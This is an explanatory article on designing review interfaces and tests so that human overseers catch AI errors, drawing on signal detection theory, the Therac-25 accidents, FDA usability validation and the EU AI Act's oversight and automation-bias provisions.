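# How to design interfaces that let human overseers catch AI errors

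## What a human reviewer needs in order to catch an AI error

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, called a reviewer or overseer, checks what the system produces or proposes and can reject, correct or stop it. Examples are a radiologist who reads a scan next to a program's markings and a programmer who approves the commands of a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs code by itself over many steps. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in high-risk uses. But reviewers often approve an AI system's mistakes. How often they do this depends on their skill and on the designer's choices about what the screen displays and in what order, how much time reviewers get, and what happens when they object.

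*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a 2025 research seminar, defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor the system and intervene when the risk calls for it. Its measure of effectiveness is how far oversight lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's institutions, uses a similar test, whether oversight has a tangible and positive effect on outcomes. By either standard, a reviewer's signature does not by itself make oversight effective.

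Human reviewers can check an AI system's work before, during or after it acts. Some approve each action in advance, which can prevent harm but requires an interruption every time. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a variant with fewer interruptions, in which Claude presents its whole plan and the user edits and approves it once. Other reviewers watch the system work and step in when something looks wrong. They need errors to become visible while there is still time to act, and a way to stop the system before that time runs out. Others review the finished work. They can take their time and see the whole, but if the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file, they find the error too late to prevent it.

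Policy documents distinguish between a human "in the loop", who takes part in every decision, and a human "on the loop", who monitors the system's overall operation (*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*). The same person may move between these roles. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on usage data in which experienced users let more of the agent's actions run without approval but also interrupted it more often.

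### When oversight can work

According to Gaube and colleagues, catching an AI error depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available intervention works. If any of these is missing, the other two don't help.

A reviewer first needs the error to be detectable. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete programming tasks with a coding agent, and planted faults in some of the agent's code. Participants readily identified faults that made the supplied checks fail with a comment naming the problem. When the code passed those checks but broke a less obvious requirement, they found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases. Reading the code closely or writing one more test would have exposed the fault, but nothing on the screen gave them a reason to do either.

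Gaube and colleagues divide this stage into three steps. The relevant information (logs, uncertainty estimates, a comparison with some outside benchmark) has to reach the reviewer, who then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A cluttered screen makes the information harder to notice, even if all of it is there. Poor training or a wrong idea of an error's consequences makes it harder to interpret correctly.

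Skill alone does not guarantee a catch. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The AI got worse on purpose: it was right 90% of the time in the first ten trials, then 60%, then 50%, then never. The participants' accuracy fell with it, from 81% to 58%. Half of them had first judged each recording alone, and those solo judgments did not get worse. So these people could hear the difference and still let the AI talk them out of it. Only 12.5% of all participants mentioned afterwards, unprompted, that the system had declined. (In the last block the experimenters also mismatched sound and picture, so the final drop has two possible causes.)

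Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible criteria for successful oversight, which are useful well beyond heart sounds. The first is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they do no worse than the person alone. Their participants failed the first criterion while the AI was good, reaching 81% with the AI when it reached 90% alone, and failed the second once the AI was bad.

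The reviewer's objection must also have an effect. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) ties oversight to both the understanding to recognize when action is needed and the control to carry it out. Gaube and colleagues later made the second requirement practical by asking whether the reviewer has the authority, expertise and willingness to intervene, and whether intervening takes an acceptable amount of time and effort. If a hospital expects its radiologists to clear a fixed number of scans per hour, every objection takes time they need to meet that quota.

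No single reviewer can deal with every kind of error. A radiologist can correct one AI-written report but cannot retrain the model that wrote it. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into three layers: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight by people who watch aggregate performance and can redesign or retrain the system, and compliance oversight by people who enforce rules and contracts. The heart-sound study suggests that systemic oversight matters because a slow decline in performance is easier to see in a chart of the last thousand cases than by reviewing one case at a time.

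The framework combines a synthesis of earlier research with a template for documenting who oversees what. Its developers filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. Nobody has yet shown that filling in the template raises the share of errors that reviewers catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a dilemma for regulators, because checklists are simple but potentially ineffective, while empirical tests with real overseers are expensive.

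### Rubber-stamping and the approval rate

Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without any evaluation that could have led to a rejection. European data protection law does not treat this as oversight. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), sets out EU guidelines under which a decision still counts as fully automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated results without influencing them.

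A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, though people often cite it as proof. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a 97% approval rate for permission prompts, in which the agent asks for consent to a single action, but adds that most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands. If 98 of every 100 outputs are fine, a perfect reviewer approves 98%. The approval rate is informative only alongside the number of bad outputs and how many of them were approved. Getting those numbers usually means planting known errors or determining later which outputs were bad.

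Reviewers often feel confident even when they have missed an error. Dissanayake and colleagues had confidence ratings for 43 missed faults, and 34 of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The rate of keystrokes and the distance the cursor traveled did not separate catches from misses, but time on the task did. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, and a larger share of that time passed without typing when they caught it. That fits with people stopping to read and think, though finding a fault also leads to extra minutes spent fixing it.

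### Signal detection theory

A reviewer's catch rate, the share of the AI's errors they detect, depends on both how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how much evidence they want before objecting. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. Its modern form emerged in the early 1950s from statistics and psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli give rise to sensations (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*).

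Suppose the reviewer forms an impression of how wrong each output looks, on a scale from "fine" to "terrible". Wrong outputs look worse on average, but impressions are noisy, so some correct outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. On a graph, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for correct outputs and one for wrong outputs. The reviewer has to choose a point on the scale and object to every output that looks worse than that. This point is the threshold, known in the technical literature as the criterion.

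Objecting to a wrong output is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Objecting to a correct output is a false alarm. Approving a correct output is called a "correct rejection" because the reviewer has rejected the suspicion of an error. Lowering the threshold for objecting increases both hits and false alarms, and raising it reduces both, but neither change makes the reviewer better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

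The distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations, measures the ability to discriminate. Its symbol is d′ ("d-prime"), and it follows from the catch rate H and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1. The threshold gets its own number, c, in the form that Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use:

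c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

When c is zero, the line is midway between the two curves. A reviewer who is reluctant to object has a positive c, and one who objects readily has a negative c.

If 20 of 1,000 AI outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches 70% of the errors and has a 5% false alarm rate will find 14 errors, miss 6, and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 correct outputs. Since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.05) is −1.64, the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) is about 2.17 and response criterion (c) is 0.56.

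Suppose the same reviewer, after complaints about needless objections, starts objecting only when fairly sure, and the false alarm rate falls to 1%. The reviewer's ability to tell errors from correct outputs hasn't changed, so d′ is still 2.17. Then z(H) is 2.17 − 2.33 = −0.16, a catch rate of about 44%. The reviewer now finds about 9 errors and raises about 10 false alarms, and c has risen to 1.24.

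| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Outputs judged correctly | Outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 100% |
| Higher threshold | 9 | 10 | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Lower threshold | 14 | 49 | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Never wrong | 20 | 0 | 100% | 98.0% |

The column of correct judgments is almost no help in choosing between these reviewers. Someone who approves everything gets 98.0% right, more than either of the two who check the outputs. Wixted gives a similar example from a memory test, in which one person scores 84% correct and another 74%. Both discriminate equally well, with a d′ of 2.0, and differ only in that the second says "yes" more readily. The approval column is no more useful, because the higher-threshold reviewer misses 11 of 20 errors but approves almost exactly as many outputs as the reviewer who is never wrong.

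If a better display improved the reviewer's discrimination, raising d′ from 2.17 to 3, the reviewer could catch about 18 of the 20 errors without raising the false alarm rate above 5%.

### Base rates and the right threshold

The base rate is how often errors occur among the outputs, here 2%. It has a large effect on what an objection is worth. At the lower threshold the reviewer objects 63 times and is right 14 times, or 22%. If half of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the same reviewer with the same threshold would find 350 errors and raise 25 false alarms, and 93% of the objections would be justified. An experiment in which the AI often fails can therefore make reviewing look far more rewarding than it is on the job. (Rarity can also change how people search, which is a separate problem.)

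Which threshold is right depends on the base rate and on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, gives the standard formula for the best one. It expresses the threshold as a likelihood ratio β, meaning how many times more likely the impression at the line is to come from a wrong output than from a correct one:

β = (share correct ÷ share wrong) × (value of approving a correct output + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

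In the example, the first factor is 980 ÷ 20, or 49. If both kinds of mistake mattered equally, the reviewer should object only when the evidence favors an error by at least 49 to 1, so they would hardly ever object. The threshold falls only when the stakes are higher for wrong outputs than for correct ones. For a reviewer with this d′, the 1% false alarm rate is best if the stakes are about 3 times as high for a wrong output as for a correct one, and the 5% rate is best if they are about 15 times as high. A reviewer of drug doses should therefore object more readily than a reviewer of restaurant tips, even if they are equally skilled and the AI is equally good at both tasks.

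A catch rate of 100% or a false alarm rate of zero makes z infinite, so researchers adjust the counts slightly, such as by adding half a case. The simple formulas also assume two bell curves of equal width, but Wixted notes that real data often depart from that. Because errors are scarce, measured catch rates also vary by chance. In a batch with 20 wrong outputs, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 70% can find anywhere from 10 to 18 of them.

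### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured these directly, and warns against using agreement with the AI as a substitute. When a system is accurate, people who accept all its output score well without judging any of it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how often a person follows the AI's recommendation from how well that person tells one situation from another.

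*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses signal detection terms to describe over-reliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes", meaning that the reviewer demands too much evidence before objecting to the AI's output. Reflexive suspicion is the opposite fault. The definition is helpful, but it leaves out reviewers who accept wrong output because they cannot see what is wrong with it. Warning them to be more careful would only give them more false alarms per error caught.

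Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of searching and judging for oneself. Researchers first established it in cockpit simulators. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not point to it, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid's recommendation even though the available evidence contradicts it.

### Designs that move only the threshold

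Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, brought signal detection theory into the debate on oversight law. They argue that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and that any feature of the task, the system or the person may affect the reviewer's sensitivity (d′), response bias (the threshold), or both. They also extend the theory to unfair outputs, where the reviewer first needs a standard of fairness because nobody can count hits and misses without one.

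An experiment with AI models shows that a reviewer's threshold for reporting an error can drop without any loss in the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked another assistant's restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. The models always saw the customer reviews that exposed the error, but the researchers varied the trace, an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken. Between no trace and the most detailed one, the catch rate barely changed (99% to 100%), while false alarms rose from 39% to 60% and accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The models' ability to discriminate, measured by d′, did not fall (2.42 to 2.68), so they were flagging more correct recommendations because their threshold had dropped. However, d′ is hard to estimate when catch rates are this close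 to 100%, and the study tested no people on these items.

Without the false alarm rate, a reader comparing studies cannot tell whether an interface improved its users' judgment or just made them more suspicious. Suppose one team reports that its interface led reviewers to catch 70% of errors, and another team reports 44%. If the false alarm rates were 5% and 1%, the two interfaces are equally good at helping people tell correct answers from wrong ones, as the worked example shows. The first has only made its users more willing to object, which a warning label could also do.

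Benk and Miller looked for such shifts in people. They gave 290 British adults sets of 16 words, which included many misleading cues, and asked whether a given theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either bare, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the thresholds did differ. The baseline c was 1.16. A bare recommendation lowered it by 0.19, a recommendation with the exploration tool by 0.21, and one with an explanation by 0.34, which is half the distance between the two thresholds in the worked example. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation stayed close to the people who worked alone, but took 48.5 seconds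 per decision, compared with 28.9 for the group with a bare recommendation.

People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their thresholds were no different from anyone else's. All the participants were lay people, and "expertise" meant knowledge relevant to word puzzles, so Benk and Miller overstate the result when they conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices.

A second caution is that a "hit" in this experiment means finding a theme that is there, which is different from catching an AI error. People with a lower threshold say a theme is present on weaker evidence, so they are more likely to catch the AI's mistake when it misses a theme, but also more likely to accept its mistake when it reports one that isn't there. Benk and Miller measured accuracy, thresholds, time and mental load. They found that a recommendation can change how much evidence a person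 requires without changing the person's accuracy, but these measures can't determine how many of the AI's errors each design let through.

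## How medical devices are tested for use errors

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between 1985 and 1987. Its operators had roughly the same job as someone reviewing AI output today, watching a screen while the machine worked and deciding whether it should continue. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what the operators saw, in most detail for two accidents at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas.

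In March 1986 the Tyler operator typed "x" for X-rays where she meant "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up to correct it, and pressed return through the remaining fields. The screen showed "verified" and then "beam ready", so she started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It classed the stop as a "treatment pause", the less serious of two kinds, and its dose display showed 6 units delivered out of 202 requested. She pressed "P" for "proceed", as she normally did after a pause.

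The patient felt a burning shock and was getting up to find help when a second one hit him. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken, so the operator learned that something was wrong when the patient pounded on the door. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, instead of the prescribed 180. The patient died five months after the accident. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient and got the same message, and that patient died within three weeks.

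Operators had reason to think pressing "P" was safe. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, describes error messages that often consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. The messages were also very common; a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She also testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose seemed virtually impossible. In signal detection terms, these operators had learned that the base rate of danger was very low, so they set a high threshold for treating a message as a sign of danger.

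The operator could not have detected the overdose by reading the screen more carefully. When an operator corrected the prescription quickly, part of the machine took up the new setting while another part kept the old one, and the software did not check for the mismatch. The intense beam then saturated the dose sensors, so the display showed an underdose. Leveson and Turner conclude that operators cannot be made responsible for verification unless they have some way to detect errors.

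They also warn against overemphasizing the user interface, which they call "really a side issue in the accidents". The older Therac-20 contained the same software error, but the error harmed nobody because separate hardware circuits kept the beam off and the machine only blew fuses. The Therac-25 relied mainly on software for this protection. After the accidents, its manufacturer added a circuit that cuts the beam after a single excessive pulse. A clearer message might have spared the first Tyler patient the second exposure, but it could not have prevented the first because it would have appeared only afterward.

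After the first accident at Tyler, company engineers spent a day there but couldn't reproduce Malfunction 54. The hospital's physicist reproduced it after the second accident, with the operator's help and some practice, because the fault appeared only when someone edited the settings as fast as an experienced typist. On the Therac-20, beginners triggered the fault. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students arrived and edited the settings in ways nobody had thought of. Both groups used the machines in ways the engineers didn't, which is a good reason to test a device with the people who will operate it.

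In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) illustrates such a test with a hypothetical infusion pump. Three participants start to purge the pump's tubing before disconnecting it from the simulated patient. Watching them doesn't explain why, but in interviews afterwards they say that the purge options on the screen confused them. Two participants who made no error mention the same confusion. The maker changes the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the error.

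### Finding the critical tasks

Two documents describe the full procedure. IEC 62366-1 is an international standard whose scope statement describes a process to "analyse, specify, develop and evaluate" a device's usability as it relates to safety (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2015). The FDA guidance recommends much the same process to manufacturers who want to sell in the United States. Both documents use "usability engineering" and "human factors engineering" interchangeably.

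The guidance defines a use error as a user's act or omission that the manufacturer did not expect, leading to a result that the user did not expect and that did or could cause harm. Device failure can contribute to the result but cannot be its only cause. If a doctor approves and sends an incorrect message written by AI, the incorrect draft is a device failure and sending it is a use error.

If a doctor sends a draft without reading it, the manufacturer would have trouble defending a claim that this was "abnormal use", which the standard excludes. FDA counts inappropriate habits that a manufacturer could have anticipated among the hazards to be controlled. Its newest definition of abnormal use, as Research Collective's *Revised Human Factors Guidance* summarizes it, covers deliberate violations that no further reasonable change to the interface could control. If sending a message takes one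 click and checking it takes three minutes and two other windows, the manufacturer can still do a lot to improve the interface.

The manufacturer starts by describing who will use the device, where, and with what training. A nurse in a noisy ward and a patient with poor eyesight at home may need different designs. In the use-related risk analysis, analysts then break the work into small steps. For a blood glucose meter, FDA lists seven, from inserting the test strip to deciding what to do about the result. At every step, the analysts ask what the user has to perceive, understand and do, how each of these could go wrong, and what harm would follow. They can start with individual mistakes and trace their consequences, or start with a feared outcome and trace its causes. They also search complaints and accident databases for problems with similar devices.

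A step is a critical task if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm, however unlikely the mistake is. The FDA's reason for ignoring likelihood is that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine in advance, and that many use errors surprise analysts when they first watch someone use the device. The rule is also sensible for AI oversight. Under it, approving a drug dose is a critical task even if the designer believes the model almost never suggests a dangerous one.

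Formative tests come next, while the design is still easy to change. Participants may work with a mock-up, think aloud, or stop to discuss a problem. Even company employees can take part, although they may know the product too well or be reluctant to criticize it. If a manufacturer skips this stage and then finds serious flaws in the final test, that test becomes in effect a late formative test, and the manufacturer has to redesign the device and test it again.

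### Design first, warnings last

When the analysis or a formative test finds a hazard, the guidance ranks the possible remedies, following the risk-management standard ISO 14971. The manufacturer should first try to eliminate the hazard through design, for example with connectors that do not fit the wrong port. If that is impossible or impractical, it should add protective measures, such as guards, interlocks that block an unsafe action, and alerts. Written warnings and training come last, because people forget their training and rarely have the manual at hand.

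The Therac-25's history fits this ranking, since its operators had messages but not the interlock that protected patients on the older machine. FDA's examples of safe design include automating functions in which people tend to make errors. But if the automation is fallible, as AI is, this removes one use error and creates another, because someone now has to notice when the automation is wrong.

Alerts are also less effective when they are often wrong. In one of FDA's hypothetical cases, a user ignores a genuine overheating warning after repeated false alarms. FDA lists reducing the false alarms as the first remedy, ahead of a stronger warning in the manual and more training.

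The last stage is the validation test, or summative test. Participants must represent the real users and perform every critical task with the final design in realistic conditions, including dim light or interruptions if these matter. They can no longer think aloud, because people don't do that at work. They must get the same training as real users will, followed by a delay long enough to forget some of it before the test. Observers record errors and close calls, in which someone makes a mistake and recovers. Interviews follow, but they cannot replace observation, since participants may make several errors without noticing any.

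A device can still reach the market after test participants fail a critical task, but the manufacturer has to find the cause and, if the interface contributed, change it and test the change. Promising extra training or a fix in the next version is not enough. Some risk may remain if the manufacturer shows that reducing it further is impossible or impractical and that the device's benefits outweigh it. In FDA's example, people skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger because, as one hypothetical participant explains, "that's just not how I do it." They had read the warning and knew about the risk of infection.

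FDA revised the guidance in August 2026, for the first time in ten years. The revision updates the definitions and removes a model report, which the agency's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026) has replaced. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the core expectations for critical tasks, redesign and validation have not changed. The 2015 edition of IEC 62366-1, which the standards bodies confirmed in 2021, is still current. The IEC is drafting a third part of the standard, with guidance on usability engineering for devices that use AI and machine learning.

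### What 15 participants can show

FDA recommends at least 15 participants for a validation test. If a device has distinct groups of users, such as patients and nurses or adults and children, FDA recommends at least 15 from each group.

Suppose a flaw in the interface makes 10% of users fail a critical task. Each participant gets through without failing with probability 0.9, and all 15 do with probability 0.9^15, about 21%. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

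1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 0.79

So about one test in five would miss this flaw altogether. The calculation also works in the other direction. If nobody fails, how high could the true failure rate still be? The usual 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^15 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.18

A test with 15 participants and no failures is compatible with almost one user in five failing. To rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs 29 participants with no failures, because 29 is the smallest n for which 0.9^n is below 0.05. If one participant fails, the required number rises to 46.

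| True failure rate | Chance that 15 participants show it at least once | Participants without a failure needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |

FDA describes validation as mainly qualitative and sets no numerical pass mark, because the purpose is to find the part of the interface that causes trouble and improve it. It does not claim that testing 15 people can establish a failure rate. To support using 15, it cites a 2003 study by Faulkner, who had 60 people use a piece of software and then drew smaller samples from them. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%, while samples of five found about 86% on average and only 55% in the worst case. The known problems were only those that had turned up somewhere in the study, so they probably would not have included a fault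 that affects one user in 500.

Fifteen participants is a reasonable minimum for finding design flaws, and a flaw that affects half the users will appear almost at once. But a test of that size is a weak basis for claiming that reviewers catch nearly all of an AI's errors. Giving each participant ten errors to find does not produce 150 independent observations, because someone who is tired or trusts the system too much will tend to miss several.

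### A test for a screen that approves AI text

Many US health systems now let AI draft replies to the messages that patients send their doctors through an online portal. The doctor reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the participants were 20 practicing primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors.

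Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft had a typo in a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and on average a doctor missed two-thirds of them. Only five doctors caught the ketoacidosis error, and only one dealt with all four errors. Depending on the error, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty draft unedited. Yet in a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

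These rates are rough because only 20 doctors took part. If 13 of them miss an error, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 85%. The researchers attribute the misses to automation bias, fatigue and the fact that most drafts were fine. But all the doctors worked with AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have overlooked the same warning signs when writing a reply from scratch. It does show that this way of checking AI text lets many serious errors through, even when more than a fifth of the drafts are wrong. Errors are probably rarer in a real inbox, and doctors may well be less alert.

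FDA's method can turn this finding into a procedure for building a better screen. The example below applies the method to message drafts. Its numerical limits are choices that a manufacturer or hospital would have to defend.

The critical task could be for the doctor to notice, before sending a reply, any content or omission that could delay urgent care or lead to wrong treatment, and to correct it, discard the draft or contact the patient. The blood clot and ketoacidosis cases clearly fall under this task. The misspelled medication does too if a patient could end up with the wrong drug. Outdated vaccine advice might not count as seriously harmful for most patients, in which case the team would still fix it but would not build the test around it.

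In the ketoacidosis case, the doctor has to see the child's symptoms, recognize what they could mean, and replace a reassuring reply with an urgent one. The screen could cause a failure at each step. The patient's message may have scrolled out of view behind the draft, the draft may have offered a plausible diagnosis before the doctor formed one, or the "Send" button may be the fastest way to the next message. Formative tests with a handful of doctors would show which of these happens. If the true miss rate is 65%, as in the simulation, a test with five doctors has a better than 99% chance of producing at least one miss.

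The order of remedies then gives the team something to try:

- **Design:** show the patient's message beside the draft at all times, copy medication names from the patient's record so that the model does not have to write them, and produce no draft at all for messages with possible signs of an emergency.
- **Protection:** require the doctor to enter how urgent the message is before the draft appears, and block sending if a drug name matches nothing in the record.
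- **Information:** add a note that AI drafts may contain errors, and train doctors with examples.

Biro and colleagues didn't compare any of these designs, so their study provides no evidence that any of them would work. The emergency filter helps only if it detects emergencies that the drafting model missed. The note at the bottom of the list is probably the easiest to add, but it may only make doctors suspicious of every draft.

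For the validation test, the team would recruit practicing doctors who had no part in the design, and a separate group of nurses if nurses also send replies. Participants would work through a realistic inbox on the final screen, with the usual time per message and some interruptions. Nobody would tell them which drafts contain errors or how many there are. Each participant would see every type of serious error once, among many sound drafts. An error would count as caught only if the participant corrects the dangerous content or omission before sending the reply. Afterwards, the team would interview participants about every miss to find out what they saw and thought.

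FDA's approach is to test the screen with at least 15 doctors and pass it if none of them misses a serious error in a way that a change to the interface could have prevented. Each miss leads to a search for the cause and, usually, a redesign and another test. A hospital that wants a numerical threshold could instead require 95% confidence that no more than 10% of doctors would miss a given error. That requires testing 29 doctors with no misses, or 46 with one miss. The screen in the simulation would have failed both standards by a wide margin.

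Either pass mark needs a limit on false alarms, such as no more than 5% of sound drafts rejected or substantially rewritten. Otherwise a screen that frightens doctors into rewriting everything would pass. A comparison group that answers the same messages without AI would also help. If doctors miss one in ten emergencies without a draft, one in ten may be the strictest reasonable limit with a draft. The comparison group would also show whether the screen meets Schlicker and colleagues' second criterion, doing no worse than the person alone.

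In ordinary device validation, participants mostly operate a working device, such as a pump, but in this test the team has to plant errors, because it can't otherwise measure how often reviewers catch them. The result holds only for the kinds of errors the team planted. After a model update, the drafts may go wrong in new and less obvious ways even though the screen looks the same. The FDA asks for a new test when a change to a device affects how people use it, and a new pattern of errors should count as such a change.

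Passing a test once does not guarantee that people will check well in daily work. Regulators approved mammography software based on its results on test sets, but it performed worse than expected in practice. Airport security keeps planting test items among real bags to see whether screeners are still paying attention.

### Automation bias in US and European rules

FDA also discusses automation bias in its rules on which software counts as a medical device. US law exempts some clinical decision-support software from device regulation. One of the four conditions for exemption is that the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

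In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA explains this condition by citing automation bias, which it expects to increase in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore does not qualify for the exemption. A program that estimates the long-term risk of heart disease might qualify, but the same program would remain a regulated device if it predicted a cardiovascular event within 24 hours.

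FDA treats the time available for checking as part of the product's intended use, and attaches a legal consequence to it. It also recommends that the maker describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies, and that the maker point out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. The most relevant information should come first, to avoid overloading the reader.

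A hospital could have software that meets every recommendation on this list and still not know whether its doctors check the software's advice or how often they catch its errors. FDA notes only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. Showing the basis for a piece of advice doesn't guarantee better judgment. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, explanations shifted people's thresholds without making them more accurate.

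Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers far more than medicine, requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, or have them developed, to design them with suitable "human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

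The clause on automation bias is weaker than the rest. It requires that the people assigned to oversight be able "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticizes the Act for putting this duty mainly on providers, although over-reliance also depends on the setting in which the system is used, such as the workload, which the deployer controls. The paper also argues that the clause would be hard to enforce, because it is unclear what would prove that a provider had failed to enable awareness. It questions whether the law should stop at awareness when it could regulate the risk of automation bias directly.

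The device rules make the weakness easier to see. Warnings and training courses make people aware of a hazard, and FDA's order of remedies puts them last. The doctors in Biro's study might all have agreed, if asked, that AI drafts can be wrong. A provider could arguably meet the clause by mentioning automation bias in the manual, without ever watching anyone use the system.

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, also ranks risk measures, with design first and information and training last. It requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance. A regulator could read these provisions together with Article 14 and ask for a catch rate from a test with real overseers. But neither article specifies who the test participants should be, how many are needed or what share of errors they have to find. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards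 that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. Those standards would be the natural place for a test procedure like the one for medical devices.

Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones this to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

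## Automation bias in cockpit simulations

The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA tested whether awareness reduces the bias, and whether a second crew member, an on-screen reminder or personal accountability reduces it more. They first measured the bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), in which 80 students flew a simple simulator, half with a computer aid and half with instruments alone.

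*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the task. Students used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch a map and a set of gauges, and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events across eight trials of about eight minutes each. For students with the aid, a panel on the same screen announced events and gave instructions for responding.

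The aid was right about 88 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The experimenters told students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so anyone who looked at them could catch every failure.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid gave no prompt (of 6) | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
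| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to the other events (of 88) | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all events (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

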